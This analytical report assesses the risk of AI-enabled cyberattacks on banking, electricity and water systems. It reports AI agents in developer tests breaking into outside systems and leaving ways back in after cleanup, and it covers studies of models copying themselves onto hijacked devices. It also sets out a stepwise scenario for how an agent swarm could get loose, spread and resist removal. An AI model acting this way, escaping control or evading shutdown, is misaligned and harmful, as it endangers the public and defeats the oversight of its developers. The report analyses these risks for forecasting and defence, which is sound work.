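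The report about Australia needs more caution. *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'*, published by the conservative American outlet The Western Journal, cites The Atlantic and says that OpenAI models got into government records in the database of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The models also tried to enter databases at three or more other agencies. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, indicated in public testimony that Australian officials would probably never have known if the company had not told them.

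Kwon's admission is consistent with the other cases. Two of Anthropic's victims noticed nothing, and nobody remarked on the wiki posts for months. There are probably more cases that nobody has found. But the companies started looking much harder after the Hugging Face incident, so the cluster of disclosures since July doesn't show that such incidents became more common.

### From a breakout to a takeover

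Amodei's scenario requires agents to do five things.

| Step | What agents have done so far | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Get loose | Broken out during developers' tests | OpenAI's agents had reduced safeguards |
| Obtain computing power | Used their developer's | Advanced chips are scarce and expensive |
| Spread | Copied themselves between machines in laboratories | The internet has no single system to break |
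| Resist removal | Left themselves ways back in, but not survived a shutdown | Developers and owners can cut them off |
| Cause large damage | Nothing close | They use techniques that defenders already know |

If each of the five steps had a 50 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, all five would succeed about 3 per cent of the time. But the steps are not fully independent. A model that is good at breaking into new machines is probably also good at keeping control of them, and a person who deliberately released a swarm could do the first two steps for it.

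On the first step, Sabin mainly points out that the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running without their usual safety filters. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected what they were doing. That is somewhat reassuring about ChatGPT, but less so about the laboratories, where developers have to keep testing models without these filters to find out what they can do. A criminal with an open-weight model also doesn't need it to escape. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor said in NPR's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) that ransomware gangs and state-sponsored hackers would have this level of ability "in a matter of months".

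Computing power is a more serious obstacle. An ordinary botnet costs little to run because the hijacked devices only follow simple orders. A swarm has to run AI models, which normally need advanced chips. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, argues that agents would need human help to obtain much more computing power because the chips are scarce and subject to export controls. Kevin Hamlen of the University of Texas at Dallas thinks the same shortage limits criminals, and that the danger will come once they can use dedicated computers for long enough.

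The Hugging Face attack partly supports them. OpenAI had given the agents an unusually large computing budget, but the agent that created the message board still began to run out and handed its work to an agent with more left. A swarm on the open internet would have no one giving it such a budget.

It might find substitutes. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has imagined agents that earn money and buy their own computing power. Theft is more plausible in the short term, as the ARTEX users with stolen accounts showed, but a stolen account works only until the model's provider closes it. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that the need for models and computers amounts to "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet".

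### Can a model copy itself?

Agents could escape Lee's leash by running a model on hijacked machines. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes experiments at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which models broke into vulnerable computers and installed working copies of themselves that could continue the attack. Experts told Live Science they were more worried about criminals automating familiar methods than about models spreading on their own.

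The usual objection to this scenario is that a leading model's files are enormous and few hijacked devices could run one. Anthropic tried to answer it in October 2026 with a study of smaller models, which Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* summarises. The models had 30 billion parameters or fewer (parameters are the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and their count is a rough measure of its size). They could already do many of the separate tasks that replication requires, and they replicated across a simplified test network, but they struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic suggested that they could get enough computing power by combining many cheap internet-connected devices.

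Anthropic projected that small models could be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. As of 6 December, that is less than four weeks away. Like Amodei's, the projection is about ability, so the absence of a rogue model by then would not refute it. Anthropic could test it by repeating the study in January.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the paper interesting and did not dispute its result, but he detected "vendor exaggeration" and said that running a small model on cheap televisions does not amount to a security crisis. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology treated the post as a hypothetical worth taking seriously after a summer of rogue agents. She said nobody yet knows how likely such an event is: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

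Ji's view is the easiest to defend. Anthropic's result weakens the argument that models are too big to spread, but smaller models are also less capable. The models that found new flaws in Firefox and took over AISI's simulated company were among the largest and best in the world, and they ran in data centres. A swarm running on televisions would probably be slower and less skilled, at least until it broke into more powerful machines. Anthropic also raised that possibility, but its experiments did not show it.

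Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told CBS News that internet traffic passes through millions of routers from different manufacturers, running different operating systems. He said there is "no central switch to flip" and that the network can survive the loss of any part. He thinks it makes no difference whether the attacker is a person or an AI model.

Misra's argument against a takeover of the entire internet is convincing, but it is weaker against a takeover of a large part of it. In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers, according to DoNews. That is a tiny share of the billions of devices online, but it is enough to overwhelm many websites. An early version of Mirai, a botnet from ten years ago, hijacked large numbers of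 devices by trying just 64 combinations of common usernames and passwords.

A model might also be better than older malware at attacking many different kinds of devices. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of methods and fails wherever none of them works. Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver worries about a worm that could work out a new way into each device it reaches. Differences between devices would then slow an attack but might not stop it. Researchers at the company Calif have already used AI to help build a worm that could spread through WeChat accounts without anyone clicking on anything, although people directed that work.

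### Removing a swarm

By 16 July Hugging Face had removed the agents from its systems and rebuilt the affected machines. The models behind them were still running on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI stopped the tests only around 20 July, after the attack was over. While cleaning up its own systems, OpenAI also deleted 22 administrator accounts that models had created. On 19 July, before that clean-up, agents running a different model regained administrator access by using material the earlier agents had left behind. They were exploiting an oversight more than resisting anyone, but the episode suggests that switching off one group of agents may not be enough.

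A model spread across hijacked devices would be harder to deal with because, as Anthropic put it, there would be "no centralized point to shut off". Misra argued that the internet has no central switch an attacker could flip, but this also means that defenders have no central switch to stop a swarm. Police could pursue the people who ran the botnets of March 2026 and sold access to the infected devices, whereas a self-directed botnet would have no human operator to arrest.

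Owners could still reset or unplug devices, manufacturers could send out fixes, and internet providers could block suspicious traffic. A device that constantly runs an AI model may also be easier to notice than one that waits for orders. No one has had to try these defenses against an opponent that adapts, so how well they would work is unknown.

### How much damage could they do?

Derek Banks of Black Hills Information Security told SC Media that nobody has seen AI agents invent a new kind of attack. He argued that if an agent could take over the internet in six to 12 months, human attackers could already exploit the same weaknesses, only more slowly and on a smaller scale. Models learn from published security research, so they are "not a source of some alien capability".

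This is a good reason to think that ordinary defences will help, but the damage could still be large. NotPetya did its damage partly through a flaw that already had a fix. Worms are expensive because of their speed and scale. Banks also dismissed stories of agents setting up message boards because his teams do not see that in their work for clients. OpenAI and its outside investigators have documented agents doing this, though only in tests.

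Some specialists think a swarm could do great harm without taking over the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could cause "many billions in damage today", because they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Much of Misra's objection would not apply to such an attack, since companies with very different equipment often depend on the same software. This risk also makes the reported RubyGems incident one of the more important ones, if the attribution is correct. Diana Kelley of Noma Security called a takeover of the entire internet "a huge leap", but considered large botnets run by poorly controlled agents a credible danger in the near term.

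Large numbers of agents may not work together as well as people fear. In Anthropic's own tests, which Kovacs described in SecurityWeek, agents in a group tended to drop information that only one of them held and go along with the apparent consensus, even when that information should have changed the outcome. The company concluded that coordination does not come automatically as individual models get smarter. The Hugging Face agents coordinated well enough to break into a company, but they had a shared goal and a scoring system.

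An attack could cut off one region's banks or power while most of the internet kept running, so the October report does not depend on Amodei's full scenario. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that agents could paralyse the internet, told CBS News that they might cut off an area by hacking a power station, or by using an authorised person's login to shut it down. Moshe Vardi of Rice University worries mainly about an industrial disaster, which he thinks an agent could cause without intending to. He said that an agent told to "test security" may do so by breaking it.

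## What would it take to cut off banking, electricity or water?

Hackers have cut off electricity and disrupted water supplies before, but only in limited areas and usually for a few hours, because staff could run the equipment by hand. A much longer outage would probably require damaging equipment that is slow to replace, and a much wider one would require attacking many companies at once, or something they all depend on. Banks share more systems than power or water companies do, so an attack could spread furthest there, and nobody can run a bank's ledger by hand. AI makes it easier to break into all three, but it helps much less against the safeguards that remain after a break-in.

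### From the office to the machinery

An electricity company can lose its email, billing and payroll without anyone's lights going out. To stop the supply, an attacker has to reach the operational technology. The basic component of this technology is the programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and operates a pump, valve or breaker in response. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (2026), Saman Zonouz of Georgia Tech compares it to the controller in a home thermostat. The controllers send their readings to a central system, where staff watch a dashboard and send commands back.

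Many companies keep this equipment on a separate network, with only a few guarded connections to the office network. An intruder who reaches it still has to work out what each device does. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC), therefore treats the break-in and the disruption as two stages. An intruder who completes the first may not be able to carry out the second.

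By the second stage, an attacker often doesn't need a software flaw. Lee and Conway point out in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that the control software is supposed to be able to open a circuit breaker remotely. (Robert M. Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, is not Rob T. Lee of SANS.) They also cite a Dragos finding that 64 per cent of patches for industrial flaws do not remove the risk, because the equipment was insecure by design. So although AI models are very good at finding new flaws, this helps an attacker less here than it does against a browser or an office network, and less than knowing the equipment does.

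Owners can't easily make the equipment safer either. *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front in the Iran war?* (McLaughlin, 2026) quotes Mike Searight, a former chief information officer of Waco, Texas, on the small computers that open valves and dose chemicals. He says the manufacturer has to certify every fix, the utility may have to take the plant offline to install it, and some flaws have no fix.

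### Electricity

To black out a city, an attacker has to open the breakers at many substations, or shut down more power stations than the grid's reserves can replace. The public record has two clear successes, both in Ukraine, and one large failure.

| Attack | What the attackers reached | Who lost power | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Three regional distribution companies, more than 50 substations | About 225,000 customers | Up to six hours |
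| Kyiv, December 2016 | One transmission substation | About a fifth of the city's consumption | Just over an hour |
| Poland, December 2025 | At least 30 wind and solar farms, two heat and power plants | No customers | – |

The 2015 attackers started by emailing infected documents. They stole staff passwords and used the companies' own remote connections to reach the control network, where they may have spent six months or more learning how it worked. On 23 December they struck all three companies within 30 minutes. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, describes several people operating the breakers remotely. The attackers also wiped computers and disabled equipment at substations to slow repairs, and they tied up one company's call centre with thousands of calls.

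Crews restored the power by switching to manual operation. Lee and Conway mostly credit Ukrainian operators who still knew how to do that, and add that the companies then went without their automation for almost a year. SANS and E-ISAC rated the effect on the national power system as low because the attack was brief and reached only a very small share of Ukraine's consumers. A utility whose engineers have always worked from a screen might need longer than six hours to restore power.

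For the 2016 attack, the hackers wrote their methods into a program, known as Industroyer or CrashOverride. According to Lee and Conway, the program did in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes. The attack disconnected about 200 megawatts of demand, according to OT Security Notes (2026). But only this last step was fast. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* concludes that the attackers probably entered the office network in early 2016, most of a year before the blackout. The laboratory counted 353 traces of their preparations that defenders had a better-than-usual chance of noticing during the 300 days before the blackout.

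The 2016 attackers also tried to disable protective relays, but failed. Dragos considers the blackout only the first step in a more ambitious attack on the grid's protection. If the relays had been disabled, a fault on the line could have destroyed equipment instead of tripping a breaker. A crew can close a breaker in minutes, but utilities often wait more than a year for a new large transformer. The length of a blackout therefore depends more on whether equipment is destroyed than on how quickly the attackers work.

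The best recent test of a determined attack on a modern European grid came in Poland on 29 December 2025, in snow and low temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, one of the country's national computer emergency teams, describes how the attackers wrecked controllers at wind and solar farms. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, which kept generating. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to interrupt generation, but that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the grid. At a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers, where suspicious activity had begun in March, security software blocked a program designed to erase the company's computers.

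CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second, smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. The intruders got in through a private mobile network that the grid operator uses to reach remote equipment. CERT Polska believes nobody had seen this route used in a real attack before, and that the faulty configuration behind it is common in other countries. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment. The attack began at about 7 a.m., according to CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. The Hacker News (2026) reported that recovery began at about 7:30, while the intruders were still in the network, and that customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

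CERT Polska blames a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB. Dragos and the security company ESET blame a different group with moderate confidence, as The Hacker News (2026) reports. Whichever group was responsible, the attackers were capable and wanted to destroy things, but they did not cut off anyone's electricity.

AI could remove a weakness in the attackers' tools. The destruction at the wind and solar farms was at least partly automated, and when an attempt on one device failed, the attackers did not go on to the next device on that part of the network. An AI agent would probably have tried something else and might have wrecked more controllers, but the Polish grid would have survived losing every farm on the list.

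The blackout in Caracas on 3 January 2026, during the American operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, may be a larger example than any in the table. It isn't clear how much of the outage hackers caused. The blackout is usually attributed to a precise cyberattack, but CyberScoop found physical damage to at least three substations.

Causing a national blackout by opening individual breakers would be hard because the United States has roughly 3,000 electricity companies. An attacker would have to get into a great many of them and stay hidden in each until the last was ready. Lee and Conway say that differences between sites protected infrastructure for decades, because attackers had to design each attack for its target. That protection is shrinking as utilities move to more standard equipment for good operational reasons. Lee and Conway's main example is PIPEDREAM, a set of attack tools that works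 on equipment in many industries. Investigators found it before anyone had used it.

But a grid can also collapse without thousands of separate failures. In April 2025, without any attack, almost all of Spain and mainland Portugal lost power within seconds when voltages rose out of control, and restoring most of the supply took until early the next morning. An attacker who knew which sites to disturb might be able to start a similar collapse, although operators plan for the sudden loss of any one large component. In the United States, such a collapse would probably stop at the edge of a region, because the country has three largely separate grids. Kevin Mandia described to Axios a big attack that includes "a bunch of cities in the Midwest" without power, which is about the scale this reasoning supports.

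AI would mostly save labour for someone attacking the grid. In 2015, a team of people spent months working on three companies. AI agents could study dozens at once, and the test on a mock power plant suggests that they can make sense of unfamiliar equipment. They are much worse at staying hidden, and a long preparation gives defenders many chances to notice them. They also cannot stop a crew from driving to a substation to restore power. With AI's help, a state's hackers could plausibly black out a region for several hours. A blackout of several weeks would still require physical damage on a scale that no hacker has caused.

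### Water

Water companies are easier to attack than power companies, but their failures spread less. The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems*, and many have very small staffs. Two people run the water and sewage systems in Cavendish, Vermont. Remote connections let employees check a distant pump without driving to it, but some leave a controller reachable from anywhere on the internet. An attacker who finds such a controller can bypass the office network and its defenses.

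Hackers disrupted water systems across the United States in late July 2026. They attacked more than 30 systems in Minnesota (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*). At least seven states were affected, according to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026). The attackers locked out operators by changing the controllers' passwords and network addresses. Some utilities lost water pressure and others had flooding. Robert Lee told McLaughlin that he could not recall another attack that affected operations at so many targets at once.

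Here is how three of the affected places coped:

- In Braham, Minnesota, with about 1,700 people, the well and the treatment plant stopped. Staff restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. The water tower usually holds enough for two days.
- Plymouth, a Minnesota city of about 80,000, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. It disconnected them and ran the equipment by hand.
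- Parts of Clayton County, near Atlanta, lost their water for a time, and the county advised residents to boil it. Officials were still waiting in August for a report on the cause.

The Clayton County advice was a sensible precaution even though the outage was short, because untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes when pressure drops. A utility may restore running water within hours but still have to tell people not to drink it.

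Failures stay local because each water system has its own wells or reservoirs, pipes and tanks. Tanks also give staff time to respond that grid operators do not have, since a grid must match supply to demand every second. A big city is a more serious target because one company may supply millions of people. UNITED24 Media reports that in August 2025 Poland's deputy prime minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the authorities had stopped an attack on a major city's water supply "at the last minute". He did not name the city, and officials have some reason to make their successes sound dramatic.

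Manual operation helps only if somebody notices the problem. The FBI and CISA warned on 22 July 2026 that Iranian hackers had tampered with the logic in controllers so that a system could become unsafe without alerting its operators, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The dashboard could look normal while the level of a chemical rose, for example. Such an attack is more dangerous than stopping a pump, but harder to carry out. Chris Hughes, one of the two operators in Cavendish, belongs to a programme that pairs rural utilities with volunteer hackers. Participants think it might be hard to poison water remotely, but Hughes came to worry that an attacker could burst a pipe by making the pressure swing.

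American intelligence agencies think Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* notes that two groups linked to Iran later claimed responsibility. Nothing in the notice from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggests that the attackers used AI. They hardly needed it, because some of the controllers still had their default username and password.

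Three weeks later, American agencies reported that hackers had used AI against industrial equipment. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) concerns a widely used family of controllers made by the German company Siemens. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) dates its publication to 19 August, while SiliconANGLE dates it to the 18th. The attackers search the internet for exposed controllers and have AI write attack scripts from public information. They disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools. The scripts can read and change a controller's memory. The main targets include water, energy, chemicals, food and manufacturing.

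The agencies think the attackers are studying their targets and improving their tools, probably to prepare for disruption later. *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, also describes reconnaissance and testing, not confirmed destructive attacks. According to the agencies, AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time that such tools require. They don't explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts, and they give no before-and-after comparison. The claim is still plausible, because current models routinely write scripts from public documentation, a task that used to require someone who knew industrial equipment.

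In attacks on water systems, AI removes a skill barrier that was already low wherever a controller was on the open internet. AI may matter more because it could let one attacker reach hundreds of towns in a day. Most towns could cope with a stopped pump if no other town needed help at the same time. But Lee and Conway say that thousands of American gas, water and electric utilities share IT contractors, and the FBI and EPA warn that when contractors set up many customers' networks in the same way, an attacker can repeat one success. The towns would then all be calling the same few people for help. An AI-assisted attack on several hundred small systems at once is probably the easiest way to cause a water incident that makes national news, even if most of the affected households never lose water.

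### Banking

People notice a banking failure when their card stops working, the cash machine won't pay out or the app won't open. An attacker can cause some of this without breaking into a bank's systems. In 2016 American prosecutors charged seven Iranians over a campaign between 2011 and 2013 that flooded the websites of 46 companies, mostly financial, with junk traffic. On some days hundreds of thousands of customers could not reach their accounts online. The attackers did not access the accounts themselves, and service returned when the traffic stopped.

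To cause a deeper outage, attackers would have to disable the core system that records a bank's balances, or the systems that move money between banks. Access to office computers does not let an intruder do this, just as it does not let one open a circuit breaker. The South Korean thieves reached customers' data through systems on the edge of the banks' networks, and payments continued. Large banks also keep a second data centre ready to take over if the first fails.

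That backup works well against a fire or a power cut, but less well against someone who alters the records. The second centre constantly copies the first, so it may copy the corrupted balances too. The bank then has to find its last clean backup and reconstruct every payment since. Many American banks belong to Sheltered Harbor, a scheme in which they store a daily copy of account data in a sealed vault that intruders should not be able to change. The vault protects people's savings more than their access to them. A bank that has lost only its servers might be back within hours, but one that no longer trusts its records could stay closed for days.

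Banks also rely on the same card networks, settlement systems, cloud providers and software suppliers, so an attack on one company can disrupt many banks. In July 2024 ransomware hit C-Edge Technologies, which provides technology to small banks in India. The operator of the country's retail payment systems disconnected the company to protect everyone else, and customers of about 300 banks could not make payments for roughly a day. Those banks handled only about 0.5 per cent of India's payments, though, so most people in the country did not notice the outage.

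Cloud providers have far larger customers. In October 2025 a technical fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to other companies, disrupted the payment app Venmo in the United States and several high-street banks in Britain. The fault lasted hours, and nobody was working against the engineers who fixed it. An attacker who got far enough into a cloud provider to cause similar disruption would try to prevent the repair, as the hackers in Ukraine did.

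Customers would notice a card network failure within minutes, but an attack on the systems banks use to settle payments with one another could go on for some time before customers felt it. On 24 February 2021 an operational error stopped the US Federal Reserve's main payment services for several hours, but shoppers could still pay by card because banks settle those purchases later.

*Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, 2020), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, models an attack that stops one of the five most active American banks from sending payments. The bank still receives money, so other banks run short. On average, the attack impairs 38 per cent of the network. If the other banks respond by hoarding cash, the missed payments total more than 2.5 times the country's daily economic output. Those payments are delayed rather than lost, and the central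 bank could lend to the banks that ran short. In the model, disruption that starts at banks with less than $10 billion in assets can also be enough to impair a major bank.

Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, published the best-known loss figure in October 2023. It modelled an attack on a major payments system and estimated that the world economy would lose $3.5 trillion over five years, with a range from $2.2 trillion in the mildest version to $16 trillion in the most severe. The central figure is less than 1 per cent of what the world would produce in that time, but 350 times the damage from NotPetya. Lloyd's earns money from cyber insurance, and nobody can check its model against a real case because no such attack has happened.

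The European Central Bank ran a more practical test in 2024, asking 109 banks how they would respond and recover if an attack got past their defences and damaged the databases of their core systems. The banks had plans, but the central bank found room for improvement, including in how they assessed their dependence on outside suppliers and estimated their losses. If banks have trouble estimating their own losses, an estimate for the whole world should have a wide margin of error.

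AI probably helps attackers more against banks than against power or water systems. A bank's systems are mostly ordinary software, which is what models attack best, and an attacker doesn't need to understand physical equipment such as turbines. An attacker could set agents to look for a flaw in one product that hundreds of banks use. Banks would still have the sealed backups and their security teams, which are among the best in any industry. A payments operator could also still cut off an infected member, as India's did.

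Data thieves have little reason to shut down a bank. A ransomware gang might not care whether a bank shuts down, and it could also accidentally shut down a shared supplier without knowing how many banks depend on it. A government at war might want to shut down many banks at once.

### Volt Typhoon

Some attackers already have much of the access they would need. Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese state. McLaughlin writes that it has spent years inside US infrastructure networks, keeping access that China could use in a conflict such as an invasion of Taiwan. In February 2024, American agencies and their allies said the group had got into communications, energy, transport and water organisations and stayed in some of them for at least five years. The hackers spent more than 300 days in the network of one victim, the small electricity and water utility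 in Littleton, Massachusetts.

No one has publicly blamed the group for an outage. Nakasone, the former National Security Agency head, told Axios that states know the risks of attacking the United States directly, because it would respond, possibly outside cyberspace too. Fear of retaliation is probably the main reason for the group's restraint, but lack of ability may be part of it. Most of the access that officials described in 2024 was to office networks, and they believed the group was still preparing for the harder step of moving into operational technology.

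AI would help Volt Typhoon less than it would help an amateur, because the group already has skilled people and plenty of time. AI agents could let it watch more networks or learn new equipment sooner, but current AI attack tools are easy to detect, and if the group were detected it could lose access that it spent years building. It would use that access to cause a blackout only if Beijing decided to, and that decision would depend much more on Taiwan than on the next AI model.

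The July water attacks suggest that governments can quickly lose their restraint once they are at war. An unnamed security expert told McLaughlin that the attacks were "almost certainly a result of the war" between the United States and Iran. A government that is already fighting has less to fear from retaliation. If Iran was responsible, its hackers chose the easiest targets and did little lasting harm, which suggests that they either had limited ability or wanted to send a warning. Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, called the attacks "a shot across the bow".

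An outage could also be accidental. In Nakasone's scenario, attackers who are not a state and do not have the best models lose control of their agents, but Axios describes the attackers in its summary as a state that has already broken into food or water systems. The accident seems possible in both cases, but a state's agent would be more dangerous because it could start from inside the network.

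## How likely is such an attack within a year, and what would count as one?

Going by the past, a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage has roughly a one-in-ten chance in any given year. AI has probably raised that chance, but too few such attacks have happened to show by how much. Attacks that cost $1 billion are much more common, and one, the Binance theft, came within three weeks of the October report. No attack publicly known by early December 2026 did anything like the damage the executives described to Axios.

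### What would count

Curi does not define "a major event", so anyone who checks the forecast in October 2027 will need a definition, and it is better to choose one before knowing the outcome. The criteria below are this report's own, and nobody at Axios or the AI companies has agreed to them.

| Level | What a single cyberattack must cause | Past example |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Losses above $1 billion | Binance theft, 2026 |
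| $10 billion | Losses above $10 billion, or more than a million people without an essential service for at least a day | NotPetya, 2017 |
| $100 billion | Losses above $100 billion | None |

The $10 billion level is the closest to the attack described in the October report. The executives worried about people losing access to their banks, the internet, electricity or water, so only those four count here as essential services.

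The damage can occur anywhere in the world, but it has to occur between 9 October 2026 and 9 October 2027. The attackers may have broken in earlier. Losses include stolen money at its value on the day of the theft, repairs, and lost business at the victim and at companies that depend on it. If a bank finds intruders and shuts itself down, the outage counts, because the attack led to it. Damage from a botched upgrade does not count, even if fear of hackers prompted the upgrade. Attacks by AI agents acting without instructions count the same as attacks by people.

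Only a single attack would count, so losses that add up across many incidents are excluded. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews 27 estimates and concludes that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. At that level, a 20 per cent rise in ordinary fraud and hacking would add $100 billion, and a 2 per cent rise would add $10 billion. AI could cause either without any one incident making the news. According to the paper, the data are too poor to detect such a rise directly, so a forecast that counted accumulated losses would be almost impossible to check. A worm counts as one attack however many computers it infects, but attacks by separate gangs count separately even if they use the same tool, such as ARTEX.

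### Must AI have been necessary?

What counts also depends on the part AI played in the attack. A loose test requires only that the attackers used AI at some stage, while a strict test requires that the attack would have failed, or stayed below the threshold, without it.

The loose test is getting easier to pass. Once most criminals use AI to write emails and code, nearly every large attack will qualify. The strict test is closer to what people mean by an AI disaster, but it requires knowing what the attackers would have done without AI, and nobody outside the group knows that about the Binance theft. The strict test is easy to apply only to runaway agents, because without AI there would be no attacker.

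It is best to record the answers to both tests and allow "unknown" for the strict one. The loose test may matter more for the political reaction that Curi's article is about, since voters and members of Congress are unlikely to wait for a forensic report.

### What the costliest attacks cost

| Attack | Loss estimate | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry worm, 2017 | $1–4 billion | Worldwide damage, extrapolated from partial data |
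| NotPetya worm, 2017 | About $10 billion | Victims and their business partners |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About $3 billion | The parent company's own costs |
| Bybit, 2025 | $1.5 billion | Stolen cryptocurrency |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | About $2.5 billion | The carmaker, its suppliers and its dealers |
| Binance, 2026 | $6.3 billion | Stolen cryptocurrency, before recoveries |

The list is probably incomplete, and the figures do not all measure the same thing. Change Healthcare handles payments between American insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. Its owner, UnitedHealth Group, reported only its own costs from the ransomware attack, which exclude the losses of hospitals that could not send bills. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the Jaguar Land Rover figure of £1.9 billion after the carmaker stopped production for about five weeks.

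NotPetya matters most, because it is the only attack on the list that might have caused $10 billion in damage. The White House estimated its damage at that amount, according to Fortune (2024). Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study that explains its method. It estimated $1.8 billion in direct damage at eight large companies and $7.3 billion in lost revenue at their customers, which together come to about $12.4 billion in today's money. The study left out Ukrainian companies, although about three quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. Adjusting for that brings the total to around $17 billion. Some of the lost sales will have gone to competitors, however, so the worldwide loss was smaller. A cruder calculation, based on a claim by Ukraine's finance minister, gives only $2.6 billion. The damage from NotPetya could therefore be above or below $10 billion.

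Estimates for older attacks are much less reliable. Witnesses at a single congressional hearing in 2003 gave figures for the SoBig worm that ranged from $500 million to $30 billion, and a later dataset lists $65 billion. An article in The Loop, an academic blog, uses the same dataset and finds that 2017 was the only year since 2008 with above-average losses from cyber catastrophes. If the old figures are even roughly right, the worst years were 2003 and 2004, long before hackers had AI. The list above leaves out these old figures because nobody can say how the consultants calculated them.

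### Halstead's argument from the base rate

John Halstead of GovAI has argued from this record that fears of AI-enabled cyberattacks are exaggerated. In Transformer's 2025 article *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, he said that the base rate of damage "just doesn't seem all that big in the grand scheme of things". NotPetya, possibly the costliest attack ever, did $10 billion of damage, or about one ten-thousandth of the world's annual economic output. Halstead added that most very large attacks cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

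The argument is a good corrective to headlines about trillions of dollars in damage. For decades, hackers have had powerful tools, poorly defended targets and support from hostile governments, yet perhaps only one attack has caused damage on the order of $10 billion, so anyone who predicts another within a year should be able to explain what has changed.

Halstead's second argument now looks weaker. He thought attacks on critical systems required so much independent work in unfamiliar surroundings that an AI able to carry them out would be "very close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work). Since then, models have taken over AISI's simulated company network and found flaws in power plant software. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, said in the same article that early attempts to have AI break into a network had produced "not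 great" results, but he expected them to improve.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, objected to using past data because nobody has records of how societies fare with language models in everything, so a reassuring history could make people "feel safer than we are". She has a point, but forecasters can't derive a different number from it. The base rate is still the best starting point, as long as they are willing to move away from it.

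### From a rate to a probability

If attacks of a certain size happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of a year with none is e^(−r), where e is about 2.718. The chance of at least one is therefore 1 − e^(−r). For one $10 billion attack per decade, *r* is 0.1 and the chance of at least one in a year is 9.5 per cent.

| Chance of at least one attack in a year | Average rate needed | Compared with one per decade |
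|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 0.10 a year | The same |
| 33% | 0.41 a year | About 4 times |
| 50% | 0.69 a year | About 7 times |
| 90% | 2.30 a year | About 23 times |

If Bridgewater's one-in-three estimate refers to an attack of about this size, it implies that the danger is now four times what it was. "Economically destabilizing" suggests a larger attack, since NotPetya did not destabilise the world economy, and that would imply a larger increase. An insider who thinks a $10 billion attack is more likely than not has to believe that the danger is at least seven times what it was. One who is 90 per cent sure has to expect more than two such attacks a year on average.

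"One per decade" is a higher rate than the record suggests. Halstead and Righetti start counting in 2009, and one attack in 17 years gives a yearly chance of just under 6 per cent. They also calculate a yearly chance of about 13 per cent for destructive worms that cost more than $1 billion, of which there were two.

The result is very different at the $1 billion level. Five attacks in the table reached that level between the start of 2017 and the October report, about one every two years, which gives a 40 per cent chance of at least one in any year. Three of the five happened in 2024 and 2025. An attack of this size was therefore fairly likely by October 2027 whether or not AI had improved, so correctly forecasting one would deserve little credit.

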